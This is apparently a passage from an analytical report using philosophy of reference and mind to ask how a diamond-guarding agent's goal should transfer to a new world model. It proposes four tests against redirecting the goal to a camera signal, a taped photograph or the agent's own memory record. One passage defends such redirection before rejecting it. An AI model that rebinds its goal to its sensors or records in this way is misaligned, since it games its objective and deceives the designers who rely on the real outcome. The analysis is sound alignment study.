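Armstrong's size criterion also works badly for this agent, because the camera and its cable are probably larger than the stone. The signal is a bad substitute because of its position in the causal chain from the stone to the agent.

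### Names and samples

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the standard account in the philosophy of language of how "diamond" could always have meant a certain kind of carbon. *Naming and Necessity* (Kripke, 1980) uses the example of Hesperus, a body seen in the evening, and Phosphorus, a body seen in the morning, which astronomers discovered are both the planet Venus. Kripke calls a name a rigid designator, meaning that it picks out the same object in every possible situation in which that object exists. If both names rigidly designate Venus, then Hesperus is Phosphorus in every possible situation in which Venus exists.

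People still had to look at the sky to learn this. Kripke points out that someone could have had the same evidence, one light in the evening and another in the morning, while looking at two different planets. He distinguishes what people can know without observation from what could have been otherwise, and concludes that an identity can be necessary even if people needed observation to discover it. He extends the account to "water is H₂O", "gold is the element with atomic number 79" and "heat is molecular motion".

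His account also distinguishes the planet from the evening light. The light's position in the evening sky helped people fix which object they were naming, but the name does not mean "the light in that position". Venus would still have been Venus if it had not been visible in the evening. In the same way, a designer may fix what "diamond" refers to by pointing a camera at some stones, and the term then refers to the stones even when nobody is looking.

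"Diamond is the camera signal" fails as a discovery because, if the identity were true, nothing could be one without being the other. The agent's own new model contains a stone under a cloth, which is a diamond without the signal, and a photograph on an empty pedestal, which produces the signal without a diamond. People could also imagine Hesperus without Phosphorus before they discovered that both are Venus, but their model was incomplete. The agent's cases come from the model that already includes the supposed discovery.

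Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, makes a similar argument with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water at normal temperatures but has a different formula, which he shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets, but correct themselves when they learn about XYZ. *Putnam on Natural-Kind Terms* summarizes his view as being that "water" refers to whatever bears the relation "same liquid" to the samples people point at. Similarly, a photograph that fools the diamond agent's camera looks like a diamond to the agent but is not one.

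In a passage that appears in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam adds that defining a word by pointing at a sample has presuppositions. If the glass he points at turns out to hold gin, he does not want anyone to accept his definition of water, and one of several fallback conditions applies instead. He also says that "same liquid" is a theoretical relation, so finding out whether it holds may take any amount of scientific work. An agent with a goal about diamonds would need both a relation of sameness and instructions for the case in which some of its samples were glass.

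The weakest part of the account is the relation of sameness. In *Externalism without Essentialism*, Jacob McDowell argues that Putnam cannot reject Kripke's claims about essences and still keep a notion of "same substance" general enough to guarantee that scientific terms keep their reference when theories change. Carbon-14 raised the same difficulty for the diamond maximizer.

Kripke also holds that most speakers get a name from other speakers, in a chain that runs back to whoever first gave it. This suggests that an artificial agent's term "diamond" refers to whatever its designer meant by it. That helps an observer who wants to judge the agent, but it helps the agent only if its program gives some weight to the designer's meaning.

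### Why a state is about the stone

Philosophers of mind face the same difficulty with perception. When a person sees a cow, the cow causes a pattern of light on the retina, and that pattern causes the thought of a cow. The thought depends on both, so it is not obvious why it is about the cow rather than the pattern. This is the problem of distal content, and Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Karen Neander have each offered an answer.

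Dretske appeals to the many ways an animal can detect a thing. An animal can recognize a cow by its shape, sound or smell, and if it can learn, it can always add new signs to the list. Over time, the thought of a cow therefore goes with the cow rather than with any fixed pattern of stimulation. This answer does little for a diamond agent with one camera and no ability to learn new signs, because a single kind of image always goes with its "diamond" state. An agent that can also weigh stones, scratch glass with them and acquire new instruments has a much better claim to have been tracking the stone.

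Fodor answers that a thought's mistaken connections depend on its correct ones. A horse on a dark night may cause the thought of a cow, but only because cows cause that thought, and cows would still cause it if horses did not. By this standard, an agent that takes a photograph of a diamond for a diamond is plainly making a mistake. The signal is a harder case because the diamond affects the agent only through it, so the thought's connection to the diamond seems to depend on its connection to the signal. Fodor replies, much as Dretske does, that the connection from cows to thoughts of cows does not depend on any one pattern of stimulation. This reply again assumes an agent with many ways of detecting the thing.

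Neander appeals to biological function. Natural selection shaped the visual system to respond to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse. Likewise, the designer installed the camera to keep track of the stone. This gives the right result even for an agent with a single camera, but the result depends on the agent's history. If training kept the agents that received the most reward, regardless of the state of the pedestal, then responding to reward could be their function.

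All three accounts concern what a state represents. An agent could represent the stone correctly and still assign value to the signal, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner does, so such an account is only one part of a rule for carrying a goal into a new model.

### Four tests

The following tests are this report's own synthesis of these arguments. Each asks a question about a proposed rebinding.

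- **Order.** In the new model, is the proposed referent an effect of the old one? Cohen's distal and proximal hypotheses differ in this way, and an effect of a thing is normally something else.
- **Separation.** Does the new model describe an intervention that produces one without the other? If so, the two are not identical, by Kripke's argument.
- **Appearance.** Did the old model already contain cases in which the thing seemed to be present but was not? If it did, the old utility function had already scored them.
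- **Approval.** If the agent acts on the rebinding, does the old goal approve of the predicted result? This extends to a change of ontology the remedy of judging plans by the agent's current values, which *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, also recommends.

The table gives the answers for five proposals.

| Proposed rebinding | Order: an effect of the old thing? | Separation: one without the other? | Appearance: did the old model cover it? | Approval: does the old goal accept the result? |
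|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon is an atom whose nucleus has six protons | no | no | not needed | yes |
| Temperature is molecular motion | no | not in a gas | not needed | yes |
| Diamond is the camera signal | yes | yes | if it allowed for camera faults | no, if it can describe the fake |
| Diamond is the agent's own record | yes | yes | rarely | no |
| A simulated diamond is a diamond | only if it copies a stone | yes | rarely | depends on the goal |

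The six protons in a carbon atom's nucleus are part of the atom, not something it causes, and without them the atom would not be carbon. An agent that rebinds "carbon" to "atoms with six protons" and acts on that definition ends up with the same stones as before.

In a simple gas, the average kinetic energy of a molecule is $\tfrac{3}{2}k_B T$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is a constant, so doubling the temperature always doubles this average. But the radiation in an evacuated oven also has a temperature, even though the oven contains no molecules. "Temperature is molecular motion" therefore fails the separation test as a general identity, though it is a real discovery about gases. De Blanc's agent, which has to keep a region at a set temperature, should adopt the discovery for air and look for something more general in a vacuum. Rebinding temperature to a thermometer reading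 would fail the order and separation tests, as the camera signal does.

**The agent's own record.** An old model rarely includes the agent's memory, so the appearance test usually can't be applied. The approval test works better, because after the agent writes "stone present" into its memory, the camera still shows an empty pedestal, which even a crude old model can describe and score 0. As before, the agent has to judge the predicted world, not its future record.

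Suppose a computer simulates a diamond atom by atom. If a programmer wrote the simulation from the laws of physics, no physical diamond caused it, so it passes the order test. It fails the separation test because the computer can produce it without any carbon. But that result assumes that a diamond must be made of carbon, which is the point in dispute. The assumption is reasonable for diamonds, since a simulated crystal can't scratch glass, but a game of chess played on a computer is a real game of chess. Whether a simulation counts depends on what people valued in the original, which the tests can't determine.

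The verdict changes again if the agent learns that its entire world is a simulation. Then every diamond it ever guarded was a simulated pattern, and no intervention within its world could separate the diamond from the pattern. "Diamonds are patterns in a computation" would be a discovery about diamonds, like learning that carbon atoms have six protons, and the agent should go on guarding the stone.

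### Where the tests fail

The order test treats any move toward the observer as suspicious, but some of these moves are genuine discoveries. Someone who values rainbows may think of them as coloured arches standing in the sky. In fact there is no such arch. Raindrops send sunlight back, and each observer sees light from different drops. The valued thing turns out to be closer to the observer's percept than it seemed, but it is still not the same as the percept, since a photograph of a rainbow is not a rainbow. The order test gives no answer here, because applying it requires finding the old object's effects, and the new model does not contain that object.

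The separation test shows that the stone and the signal are different things, but not which of them the old goal was about. The label "no diamond" in the new model does not settle this for an agent that uses de Blanc's procedure, because the procedure ignores labels.

The appearance test can be informative, as the example with two old states shows. There, the camera showed a stone image 1% of the time when there was no diamond, and $U$ gave that case 0. The old model therefore distinguished the image from the stone, and the old goal was not about the image. The old model did not include a fake that stays in place and reliably produces the image.

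Improving the camera made de Blanc's rule more likely to accept a picture, and if the old camera were perfect, even this evidence that accepting one is a mistake would disappear. A stone image would occur exactly when the stone was there, so a function that gives 1 to the stone would be indistinguishable from a function that gives 1 to its image, and the old model would not determine which of the two was the goal.

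Relativity has two quantities that each play part of the role of Newton's mass, and Hartry Field argued that there may be no fact about which one Newton's word "mass" referred to. If the diamond agent's old model had a perfect camera, its term for diamonds might be indeterminate in the same way, at least judging by the agent's own contents. The designer's intentions, or the reasons for installing the camera, could still determine what the term refers to.

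The approval test is circular in exactly these cases. To apply the old goal, the agent has to describe the predicted result in the old model's terms, using the translation it is testing. The redirecting $\phi$ translates the photograph as "diamond", so the result satisfies the old goal.

The agent can avoid some of the circularity by giving the old model the percepts that the plan would produce, including those from before the photograph went up. Suppose a thief takes the stone, the camera shows an empty pedestal five times, and then the agent tapes up a photograph and the camera shows a stone six times. The old two-state model assumes that nothing on the pedestal ever changes. If it starts at even odds, it ends up assigning 99% probability to a diamond, because the sequence has one more stone image than empty images. But it gives the sequence itself a probability of roughly one in 20 billion,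 compared with nearly one half for eleven stone images.

Such a low probability suggests that the old model cannot describe what happened, so the agent should treat that model's approval as uninformative. This refinement catches a clumsy fake but misses a swap so smooth that the camera never shows an empty pedestal, because the old model would not assign that footage a low probability.

### The phenomenalist's reply

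The tests assume that the stone is more than the percepts it produces. John Stuart Mill denied this in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and matter* (2005), he started from the doctrine, which he thought everyone accepted, that an object's attributes consist in its power to excite sensations. He concluded that matter is the "permanent possibility of sensation". On his account, a sheet of white paper on a table does not vanish when he goes into another room, since he could have the same sensations again by going back. On this view, called phenomenalism, a diamond is just a standing possibility of certain percepts.

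If Mill is right, an agent that equates its diamond with percepts has made only the small mistake of choosing the wrong percepts. The possibilities that make up a diamond include what the agent would feel if it touched the pedestal, what it would see if it peeled the lens, and what a visitor standing in the room would see. A photograph on the lens supplies one image and none of the rest. Mill's theory gives even less support to the agent that edits its record, because "stone present" in memory is a belief about possible percepts and creates none of them.

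De Blanc's procedure resembles phenomenalism, since it matches states by the percepts they would lead to under each action. It accepted the photograph because it used only the actions and sensors the agent happened to have, a limit that does not apply to Mill's possibilities of sensation.

The phenomenalist has a stronger reply when a forgery would survive every possible check by anyone. The tests then rely on a variable $x$ that affects no percept, past or future. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Mill rejected any inference from experience to a cause beyond all possible experience. By his standard, "there is really no diamond" would state no further fact.

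This reply is hard to refute, but it rarely applies to redirection. The redirected agent's model represents the forgery, and the agent normally adopted that model because it predicted percepts better than the old one. So some of the agent's experience is evidence about whether there is a forgery, even if only the memory of taping up the photograph. The exception is an agent that infers an undetectable forgery only because the simplest laws imply one.

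Mill's critics doubted that he could explain objects at all. A reviewer in The Spectator objected in June 1865 that an involuntary sensation is still a sensation and cannot become something external. Sleepiness is involuntary and recurs at regular intervals, yet nobody takes it for an object. In his introduction to the standard edition, *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy* (1979), Alan Ryan writes that even Mill's admirers do not rate the book highly, though its analysis of matter has kept some interest as an example.

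### The agent that values experience

An agent may grant that stones exist outside its experience and still care only about its experience. In a 1974 thought experiment, Robert Nozick asked whether people would enter an "experience machine" that gave them any experiences they liked, without their knowing that none of it was real. He expected people to refuse, and argued that they must therefore care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. For instance, they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

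*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* observes that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the experience machine, while an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies people who would enter as having goals about observations. Refusing to enter is weaker evidence of goals about the world than it looks, because people may distrust the machine or prefer the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay.

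The experiment concerns what people value, so it can't show that an agent with other values has made an error. A defender of the redirected agent could say that the agent learned something about itself. Suppose a collector pays for old wines for years, then finds in a blind tasting that he can't tell them from cheap ones and never cared about anything except the taste. He has discovered what his goal was rather than changed the subject, and he can stop paying for the age of the bottle. On this defence, the diamond agent has discovered that it only ever wanted the image, and that the stone was only a means of getting it.

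This is a good defence of the collector, whose values nobody wrote down and who may well have misjudged them. But the diamond agent's old utility function is on record, and it gives a definite score to cases in which only the stone or only the image is present. Suppose a cloth had fallen over the lens while the stone was on the pedestal. If the old function gave this case 1, the agent's goal was never the image. The defence is open only to an agent whose old function would have given this case 0, or whose old model could not represent the cloth.
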